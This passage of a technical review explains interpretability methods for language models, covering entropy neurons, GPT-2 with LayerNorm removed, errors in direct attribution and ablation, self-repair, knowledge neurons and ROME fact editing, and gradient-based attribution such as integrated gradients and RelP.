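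Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, Pythia 1.4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They dropped the requirement that an entropy neuron have a long value, because in Llama 3 8B the neurons that write to unread directions have relatively short values. They then tested prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could answer from the prompt ("Italy"), from its training ("France"), or with something else.

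Replacing the activations of 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 with their averages switched 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor training to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Of the answers that had come from training, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets. Replacing the entropy neurons' activations changed more answers than doing the same to about 99% of random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama 3 8B and GPT-2. In Mistral and Pythia the figure was only about 91–93%, so the evidence for those models is weaker.

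These switches also show that the neurons do more than adjust confidence. The model always output its top-ranked token, and multiplying all logits by the same positive number can't change which token ranks first. In models with LayerNorm, the final bias adds to each token's logit its own constant, which doesn't shrink with the rest, so a change of scale could alter a close ranking. Llama's RMSNorm has no such bias, so its switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects.

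*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. The two kinds of model often differ in confidence, but they had nearly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, and the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference. The comparison used only weights, so it can't rule out that the same neurons are active more often or more strongly after further training.

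### What freezing the scale leaves out

Removing a neuron changes the final scale from $\sigma$, the value that direct attribution holds fixed, to some other value $\sigma'$. With all other components unchanged, the logit falls by

$$\text{neuron's share}+\text{everything else's share}\times\left(1-\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\right).$$

The second term is the error from freezing the scale. In the example with $(3,4)$, the neuron's share is 0, the share of everything else is 0.6, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is $5/3$. The formula gives −0.4, so removing the neuron raises A's score by 0.4. The same formula explains why removing neuron 1 in the earlier three-neuron example lowered A's logit by only half the neuron's share.

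The scale changes little if the neuron's contribution is short and roughly at a right angle to the rest of the stream. At a right angle, a contribution one-tenth as long as the rest lengthens the stream by only 0.5%, and one that is a hundredth as long lengthens it by 0.005%. If the contribution points in the same direction as the rest, one that is a tenth as long lengthens the stream by 10%.

A small change in scale can matter more than a neuron's small share of the logit, because it rescales the contributions of all the other components. Suppose a neuron has a share of 0.05, the other components contribute 15 to the logit, and the neuron lengthens the stream by 0.5%. The error in the share is then about −0.075, so removing the neuron raises the logit by about 0.025, although its share is positive.

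*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists normalisation as the mildest of three sources of error in direct attribution for early attention heads, after the responses of later attention layers and of later feed-forward layers. According to the paper, normalisation doesn't change the heads' ranking because all heads at a given step share roughly the same scale. This holds for the heads' attributed shares but not necessarily for the effects of removing them, since each removal changes the scale by a different amount.

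*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured part of this effect in GPT-2 Small by removing a group of attention heads and observing the backup heads that compensate for them. With the scales of all LayerNorm layers frozen, the backup heads kept 81% of their increase, so about a fifth of their response depended on the change in scale at one or more layers.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, mentioned earlier, let us test direct attribution where the scale can't change. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced each LayerNorm's denominator with a fixed number close to its average, which leaves a linear map. Replacing them all at once ruined the models, so the researchers replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning on web text, starting with those before the feed-forward layers and finishing with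 the final one. An extra loss term penalised differences in the stream's scale between positions.

As a control, they fine-tuned the same models for just as long with LayerNorm in place. The table gives the loss per token on the Pile, a different text collection, excluding samples with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed |
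|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing normalisation raised the loss by 0.01 to 0.06 compared with the control. Fine-tuning itself accounts for some of the apparent increase over the original model, and for most of it in GPT-2 Large. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap with the control.

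The failure was worse on the unfiltered Pile, where GPT-2 XL's average loss was 130 because of just three of the 10,000 samples. Those samples contained tokens or combinations of tokens that were missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on single tokens reached about five million. A final normalisation fixes the stream's length before the unembedding, so the logits can't grow without limit.

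Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that the final normalisation prevents a model from reducing its loss just by lengthening the last residual stream vector. Without it, a longer vector lowers the loss whenever the correct token already ranks first, so training keeps pushing the logits up. In small models trained on simple stories, removing only the internal normalisations raised the loss by 0.7–1.5%. Removing the final one as well raised it by 0.8–1.8%, with an added loss term to control the stream's length. Removing only the internal normalisations is more stable, but entropy neurons would still be able to act through the final one, and the resulting error in direct attribution would remain.

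*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) also removed all 25 normalisations from a modified model of GPT-2's size, and the loss rose by only 0.009. The model trained for 5,000 more steps during the removal, which may have hidden part of the effect on the loss.

### How far direct attribution was off

Baroni and colleagues subtracted each attention head's output from the final residual stream and measured the change in the correct token's logit, which they call the direct effect. They compared this change with the head's share of the logit. Unlike Stolfo and colleagues, they recalculated the final normalisation after the subtraction, so the two papers use "direct effect" for different quantities.

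In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the measured effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. It was 58% in the fine-tuned control and necessarily 0% without LayerNorm, because the final map is then linear. The 49% applies to attention heads, though, and a head usually writes much more than a neuron does. Some of the error may also be the same for all tokens, and that part would not affect the probabilities.

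Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium stopped the entropy neurons from affecting its predictions. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest with their averages. In the original model, this lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, it changed neither the entropy nor the loss. The same three neurons still had long value vectors and an even effect on the logits, so a search based on weights would still have selected them.

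The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons explains only part of this. When the researchers disabled the top three entropy neurons in the fine-tuned control for GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but its loss still differed by 0.06. GPT-2 XL fits the account less well, because disabling its top three neurons affected confidence in the opposite direction to the smaller models, and removing LayerNorm made it only slightly more confident than the original.

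### Whether gradients do better

A gradient through the final normalisation does account for changes in scale. In the example with $(3,4)$, the gradient of A's score is $(0.128,\,-0.096)$. Multiplying it by the neuron's contribution of $(0,4)$ gives −0.38, close to the true effect of −0.4. But the incoming stream then gets a credit of +0.38, so the two credits sum to zero instead of A's score of 0.6. The sum is always zero because lengthening the whole stream doesn't change the score. The gradient also depends on where it is computed. At $(3,0)$, before the neuron has written anything, the gradient in the neuron's direction is zero.

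*READ* (2026) indicates how much this matters in practice, although for a video classifier. Normalisation cancelled 32–44% of the output direction. A typical block changed the stream by 24% of its length and the first block by 97%, too much for a single gradient to describe well. The method therefore averages the gradient over the path from the stream before a block to the stream after it. In the example, this gives the neuron exactly −0.4.

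*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) recommends freezing the scale when computing gradients. When a component is removed, normalisation amplifies the others, and according to the paper this compensation hides the component's importance. Freezing the scale is reasonable for finding out what a component writes, but it would discard most of an entropy neuron's effect, because such a neuron acts mainly by changing the scale.

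Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of actually copying the residual stream before each block, using 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to choose between names. Many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the errors in the estimates, but removing it did not make them more accurate, so other non-linear parts of the network probably cause most of the error. The test covered one task and whole residual stream vectors, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of single neurons.

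### Massive activations

Freezing the scale is least accurate for a component that supplies most of the stream's length. Many models have such components and develop massive activations, in which a few coordinates, usually at the first token, have values far larger than the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traced these activations in Qwen3 4B to layer 7, where the feed-forward layer suddenly enlarges the first token's stream along a few coordinates. The residual stream then carries this large vector through the later layers.

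Baroni and colleagues found that in an early layer of GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's residual stream vector jumped from about 500 to 3,600, mainly because of attention. If the added vector is at a right angle to the earlier content, normalisation shrinks that content to about a seventh of its previous size. Removing the source of the added vector would undo this shrinkage, but shares of credit computed with the normalisation scale held fixed would miss that change.

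Freezing the scale becomes more accurate for ordinary neurons at the same position, because their contributions change the length of a longer stream less. A contribution of length 50, at a right angle to the stream, lengthens a stream of length 500 by 0.5% but one of length 3,600 by only 0.01%. At other positions, the final scale does not include the first token's massive activation, which can affect predictions there only through attention.

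*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that a coordinate can grow very large without much altering what the next block computes, because that computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length. Once one coordinate dominates, further growth barely changes the vector's direction. But the other coordinates still shrink after normalisation, roughly halving each time the dominant one doubles.

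Massive activations seem to depend partly on normalisation. Without LayerNorm, the first token's stream in GPT-2 Medium stayed between about 300 and 500 in length. The extra loss term discouraged differences in scale, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without it. Other changes to the architecture may not prevent massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the final answer, and the massive activations reappeared inside it.

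## Removal experiments: why deleting a neuron can misstate its role

Unlike direct attribution, which holds the rest of the network fixed, ablation replaces a neuron's activation with another value and lets the rest of the network respond. The resulting change in the output is the neuron's total effect, which depends on the replacement value as well as on the neuron.

### What to put in a neuron's place

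Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the text being studied, 4 on average and 3 on some other text. Suppose also that each unit of activation adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and that nothing else in the model responds to changes in it.

| Replacement | New activation | Drop in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 1 |
| Value from the other text (resample ablation) | 3 | 2 |

Zero ablation removes everything the neuron writes, including the 4 units it writes on a typical text, which act much like a bias. Mean ablation keeps those 4 units and removes only what is specific to this text. The result of resample ablation depends on which other text is used, so researchers usually average over several.

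Researchers have no agreed default for what should replace a removed component's output. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses mean ablation for attention heads and calls it the conservative choice because it keeps the head's average output in place. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that mean ablation of neurons gave more variable results than zero ablation, so it uses zero ablation.

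Setting a neuron to zero or to its mean may give it a value it never takes. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one text in ten and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, which occurs on no text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce. They measured one symptom of this, a change in the final normalisation scale, by ablating a head in Pythia 160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation shrank the scale on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and resample ablation on 91%. For a head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. Only the final normalisation could have caused this, because nothing else came after the head.

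Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the asserted fact. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{v-m}{a-m},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}.$$

The dose is 1 if the activation stays as it is, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value. With activations of 5 and 3, zero ablation gives a dose of −4, so it moves the activation four times as far past the midpoint as the false statement does. With activations of 4.1 and 3.9, the dose is −40. Zeroing such a neuron deletes its information about which statement is true, and can also act like a greatly exaggerated signal for the opposite answer. The strength of that signal varies from pair to pair,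 outside the experimenter's control.

### Effects that sum to 0% or 200%

Even with a better baseline, removing a neuron can misstate its role when its effect depends on another neuron. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1, and later layers turn their activations $a$ and $b$ into a contribution to the logit. If the contribution is $\min(1,\,a+b)$, either neuron alone is enough to produce the full contribution of 1. (Two later ReLU neurons can compute this as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$.) If the contribution is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, both neurons are needed to produce any contribution.

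| Neurons kept | Interchangeable: $\min(1,\,a+b)$ | Jointly necessary: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce a contribution. Removing one while keeping the other changes nothing, so the effects of the two separate removals sum to 0% of the contribution. If both neurons are needed, removing either one eliminates the whole contribution, and the effects sum to 200%.

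The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, always gives shares that sum to 100%. One adds the neurons in every possible order and averages what each neuron contributes when it joins. Writing $F$ for the contribution with a given set of neurons kept, neuron 1's share is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[F(\{1\})-F(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[F(\{1,2\})-F(\{2\})\big].$$

Each neuron's Shapley value is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0$ if the two neurons are interchangeable and $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot1$ if they are jointly necessary. Both equal one half, so an engineer can't tell from the Shapley value whether deleting one neuron would lower $F$. The interaction term $F(\{1,2\})-F(\{1\})-F(\{2\})+F(\varnothing)$ does distinguish the two cases, since it is −1 for the interchangeable pair and +1 for the jointly necessary pair.

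Shapley values also depend on the baseline, since "removing" a neuron still means replacing its activation with some other value. Calculating them exactly requires a result for every subset of neurons, which is 64 subsets for six neurons and about a trillion for 40.

### Six neurons that follow "an"

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested all 64 subsets of six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, each in a different layer. After "an", these neurons promote words that start with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing all six changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means the predicted probabilities stayed the same.

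For the subset test, the researchers used 100 prompts on which the group had already passed tests of its importance. They zeroed almost all neurons outside the group in the six layers, so that only group members could compensate for one another in those layers.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
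| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons reduces the group's effect by about 0.01 at most, so the six reductions add up to little more than 1% of the full effect. But the layer-14 neuron alone produces 86% of the full effect. A Shapley value would average that neuron's contributions over every order in which the neurons could be added, from 3.88 when it is added first to almost nothing when it is added last.

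Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. These results describe a minority of predictions, since Shilov and colleagues found groups that could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Redundancy also occurs among attention heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that removing a whole group of heads involved in copying repeated text did far more damage than removing its parts separately did in total.

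### How later layers compensate

In the examples so far, the substitutes were already active before the removal. Later components can also change their output in response to a removal. McGrath and colleagues tested this in Chinchilla 7B by ablating one layer at a time on their 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, and measured every layer's direct effect on the top token before and after the replacement.

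For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. They had expected a drop at least that large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. This increase and the weaker suppression by late feed-forward layers described earlier together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where both responses were strongest. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier work had suggested as the cause because it trains a model to cope with missing parts.

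These ablations removed whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They define self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit minus the actual drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

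Self-repair occurred for many late-layer attention heads in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss of the head's direct effect, so removing a head that had favoured the correct token raised that token's logit.

Part of the self-repair comes from the change in the final normalisation scale. On the tokens where each head had its largest direct effects, this change restored about 30% of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and normalisation restores 0.3 out of a total repair of 0.6, normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the repair. They treat the number as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values.

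Single neurons can provide much of the remaining compensation for a removed head. When one late head was removed from Llama 7B, the most responsive neuron in the last feed-forward layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that effect was largest. But the neurons that compensate change with the text. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

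### Backups and released suppression

Rushing and Nanda show that a removal experiment can measure self-repair even when no backup component switches on. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one always subtracts 0.7 of whatever the early one adds. Removing the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the later component then has nothing to subtract. The remaining 0.7 counts as self-repair.

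Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains most compensation. They asked four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, whether statements were true. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two neurons with their values on the partner statement cut the total effect on the verdict by 53–57%. The researchers then varied the strength of this replacement and measured how much 81 later directions, including neurons and parts of attention heads, contributed to the verdict. Most of these directions were unhelpful or inert in the intact model.

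The contribution of a later direction $r$ approximately followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

With $\mathrm{own}_r=1$ and $\gamma_r=-3$, for example, the direction contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1. It follows the same rule in all three cases, although in an ablation study it would appear to compensate for the deletion. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

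The straight line is evidence against a component that stays idle until the signal drops below some threshold. The line held only between doses of −1 and 1, and a different smooth curve might fit the five doses in that range equally well. The researchers chose directions whose token scores featured words about truth or falsity, so the 52-to-16 split isn't an estimate for the whole model.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is compatible with the 30% figure for attention heads, because deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping in the partner's activation doesn't necessarily do so.

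Other work from 2026 suggests that both mechanisms occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia 410M, one at a time. The backup heads responded more strongly, while the suppression by other heads fell almost to zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* identifies backup heads by how much more important they become after such a removal. It also proves that measurements of single heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head, so ablating heads one at a time cannot guarantee finding the backup.

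Components also often oppose each other when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. An ablation in such a model therefore removes both a contribution and some of the correction it would have received. GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern, so the pattern can't be the only cause of self-repair.

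### Neurons that seem to hold facts

Facts are a natural test case for the dictionary reading, because a key could match "the capital of Ireland is" and its value could supply "Dublin". In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched for entries like this in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They used 27,738 facts, each with several differently worded prompts.

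"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" scored each neuron in BERT by raising its activation in steps from zero to its actual value and adding up the gradients of the correct answer's probability. For each fact, the researchers kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score on most of the fact's prompts. This gave an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. That average is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because the researchers adjusted the selection cut-off until the average fell between two and five.

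The interventions are more informative. Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activations lowered it by 1.5%. The knowledge neurons were also fairly specific, with an average activation of 0.49 on web texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, but 0.02 on texts selected only for the subject. Still, a 29% reduction takes an answer from a probability of 0.8 to about 0.57, so most of the probability remains.

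Dai and colleagues then tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from each knowledge neuron's value and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top prediction for 34% of facts, compared with none when they edited random neurons. The choice of neurons therefore matters. But the edit writes the new answer directly into the value, so it could work in any neuron that is active on the right prompts, whether or not that neuron held the old answer.

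*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, the search found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require them. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together as well as the grammatical rule. Zeroing these neurons shifted probabilities but reversed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, the paper cites success rates of 1.7% to 47.9% for knowledge-neuron edits, depending on the model and dataset.

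Redundancy could explain small effects like these. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes earlier research that found "degenerate" knowledge neurons, several of which carry the same fact. A weak effect from zeroing a few neurons is therefore compatible with feed-forward layers storing the fact, but it doesn't show that those few neurons store it.

In GPT-2 Small, as mentioned earlier, zeroing 20 selected neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points, which is harder to explain this way. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the group of 27 neurons to which Balogh had assigned general roles, compared with 0.18 expected from random selection. Balogh concludes that these neurons influence which information gets through and that the facts come from attention. Removing attention heads lowered the correct answer's probability, but only by 1.4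 points. Facts could still be stored in earlier layers, which the test did not cover.

### Editing a fact without finding it

ROME, a later method by Meng and colleagues, edits facts much more reliably. It changes the value matrix of one feed-forward layer so that the vector for a subject, such as "Canada", retrieves a new answer. Its designers chose the layer with causal tracing. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations one place at a time to see which restorations bring the answer back.

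If tracing reveals where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range usually edited. Yet the editing method ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6, its default, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

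Scores this close to 100% left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other kinds of edits, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods. There the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They think it answers a different question, which is where the model carries information about a fact during a run, and that many layers could store a fact even if only some of them actually do.

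Successful edits can also be narrow. Niu and colleagues found that ROME changed the target answer in 96–100% of cases but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" for treating a toothache, GPT-2 XL still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After another edit, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still placed Rome in Italy. This second failure is less of a problem for the dictionary reading than for calling what the model stores "knowledge", because a dictionary can list Rome under Canada without listing Canada under Rome.

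### Neurons for people and places

There is now evidence for a more limited claim about localised retrieval. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that identify a subject, such as Barack Obama, instead of storing each fact about it. (Geva, who led the original key–value study, is a co-author.) For each of 200 well-known people and places, they selected the neuron with the most consistently high activation across prompts about that subject. In Qwen2.5 7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

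Suppressing a subject's neuron impaired recall of that subject, without destabilising the model, in 131 of the 200 cases. When the Obama neuron's activation was multiplied by −3, a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Multiplying by a negative number is a stronger intervention than removal because it reverses the neuron's output. The result shows that the neuron can selectively disrupt recall of one subject, but not that recall would fail if the neuron were silent.

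The reverse experiment is more convincing. The researchers replaced the subject's name with "X", gave X the average vector of many subjects, and switched on one subject's neuron. On 109 questions the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they switched on another subject's neuron or none. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention separately for each subject, which may make the result look better than a fixed strength would. The effects were also weaker in the six other models they tested.

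Practical work still relies on localisation. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes facts as often stored as key–value memories in feed-forward layers, and says that mainstream editing methods change the value matrices of early layers. *SCAN* (2026) traces a circuit for each fact to decide what to edit, and reports better results than other methods on almost all measures after 1,000 successive edits. Such a success would be evidence that a fact is stored where the edit was made only if the same edit failed elsewhere in the network.

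### What an edit or deletion says about storage

Suppose an early neuron adds $(3,0)$ to the stream, where the first coordinate is the logit of "Ottawa" and the second is the logit of "Rome". Someone edits a later neuron so that it adds $(0,5)$. The model now answers "Rome", but the early neuron still adds $(3,0)$, so disabling the edited neuron brings "Ottawa" back.

Real edits seem to leave the original facts in place too. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) studied ROME and MEMIT, a related method that spreads the change over several layers. A sparse mask trained on a small set of edits could also recover the original answers for other edited facts. The mask worked by reducing the unusually strong attention that the edits attract, which suggests that the edits override the stored fact instead of replacing it.

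Each kind of intervention therefore supports a different claim:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a neuron's value changes the answer | The neuron is active on the prompt, and its output can affect the answer | Whether the old answer came from that neuron |
| Zeroing a neuron makes the answer less likely | The answer depends on the neuron under that baseline | Whether the neuron supplies the fact, identifies the subject or affects other components |
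| Zeroing a neuron changes nothing | The model can manage without it | Whether the neuron contributes when it is present |
| Switching on a neuron produces the answer | The neuron can trigger recall | Whether recall normally depends on it, and where the answer itself is stored |

Deleting neurons is most informative when the experiment also measures something the deletion should leave unchanged. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) did this with a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. The researchers collected 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit, and set the neurons associated with one of the cells to their average activations. The probability of that cell's digit fell by 0.59, while the other cell's logit barely changed. The neurons are in the last layer, so no later layer could compensate. However, the correct digit already ranked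 first in the middle layers, so the deletion shows which neurons make the model commit to a digit it had already worked out.

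## Attribution methods compared: which neurons get the credit

Removing neurons one at a time takes a lot of computation, because each removal needs its own run of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B for a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token position. Researchers therefore often estimate all the effects at once from gradients. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the output score changes with its activation, and a single backward pass computes it for every neuron.

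### Activation times gradient

Let $F$ be the score to explain, such as a logit or the gap between two logits. If a neuron has activation $a_i$ and a baseline value $a_i'$, the simplest estimate of its credit is

$$(a_i-a_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

This is activation times gradient when the baseline is zero, and attribution patching when the baseline comes from another prompt. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total to score all neurons.

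Unlike raw activations, these credits stay the same under the rescalings and sign reversals described earlier, because those changes multiply a neuron's activation by some factor and its gradient by the inverse of that factor.

Activation times gradient also counts a neuron's indirect effects through later neurons, which direct attribution leaves out. In an earlier example, an early neuron subtracted 0.2 from token A's logit and activated a later neuron, which added 2. Direct attribution gives the early neuron −0.2, while activation times gradient gives it 1.8, which is exactly how much the logit falls when that neuron is removed. The later neuron still gets 2, so the two credits sum to 3.8 although the logit is only 1.8. This sum counts the later neuron's contribution twice, once in each layer, so we can expect credits to add up to the logit only if we sum them within one layer and include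 whatever bypasses that layer.

Even within one layer, the credits may not add up to the score. Suppose two activations, 2 and 3, multiply to give a score of 6. Their gradients are 3 and 2, so crediting each neuron with its activation times its gradient gives $2\times3=6$ and $3\times2=6$, a total of 12 instead of 6.

The table compares several methods on three small functions, all with a baseline of zero. For functions with two inputs, each cell lists the credit given to $x_1$, then to $x_2$.

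| Function and input | Score | Activation × gradient | Integrated gradients | RelP | Shapley value | Effect of zeroing each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) | 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Integrated gradients

The last two functions come from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The third function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

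Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives the correct credit of 1. In general, the credits sum to the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of the credits their meaning.

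Two methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the total differently. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

They designed the method for a network's inputs, and researchers have since adapted it to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* lists three versions and warns that such adaptations do not necessarily keep the original properties. The credits depend on which activations move along the path. In the product example, moving both activations together from zero to $(2,3)$ gives each a credit of 3. Moving each one separately, with the other held at its actual value, gives each a credit of 6, which is the effect of zeroing it. The credits then sum to 12, while the score is 6.

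The integral also has to be approximated by a sum over several points on the path, each with its own backward pass.

### RelP and the half rule

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older way of passing credit backwards through a network. The model runs normally, but the backward pass treats some quantities as constants:

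| Operation | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | The scale that divides the stream |
| Swish, $z\,\sigma(z)$, also called SiLU | The sigmoid $\sigma(z)$ |
| Attention | The attention weights |

When two quantities are multiplied, as in a gated neuron, the half rule passes half of the gradient to each. For the product $2\times3$, each factor gets a credit of 3, and the credits sum to 6.

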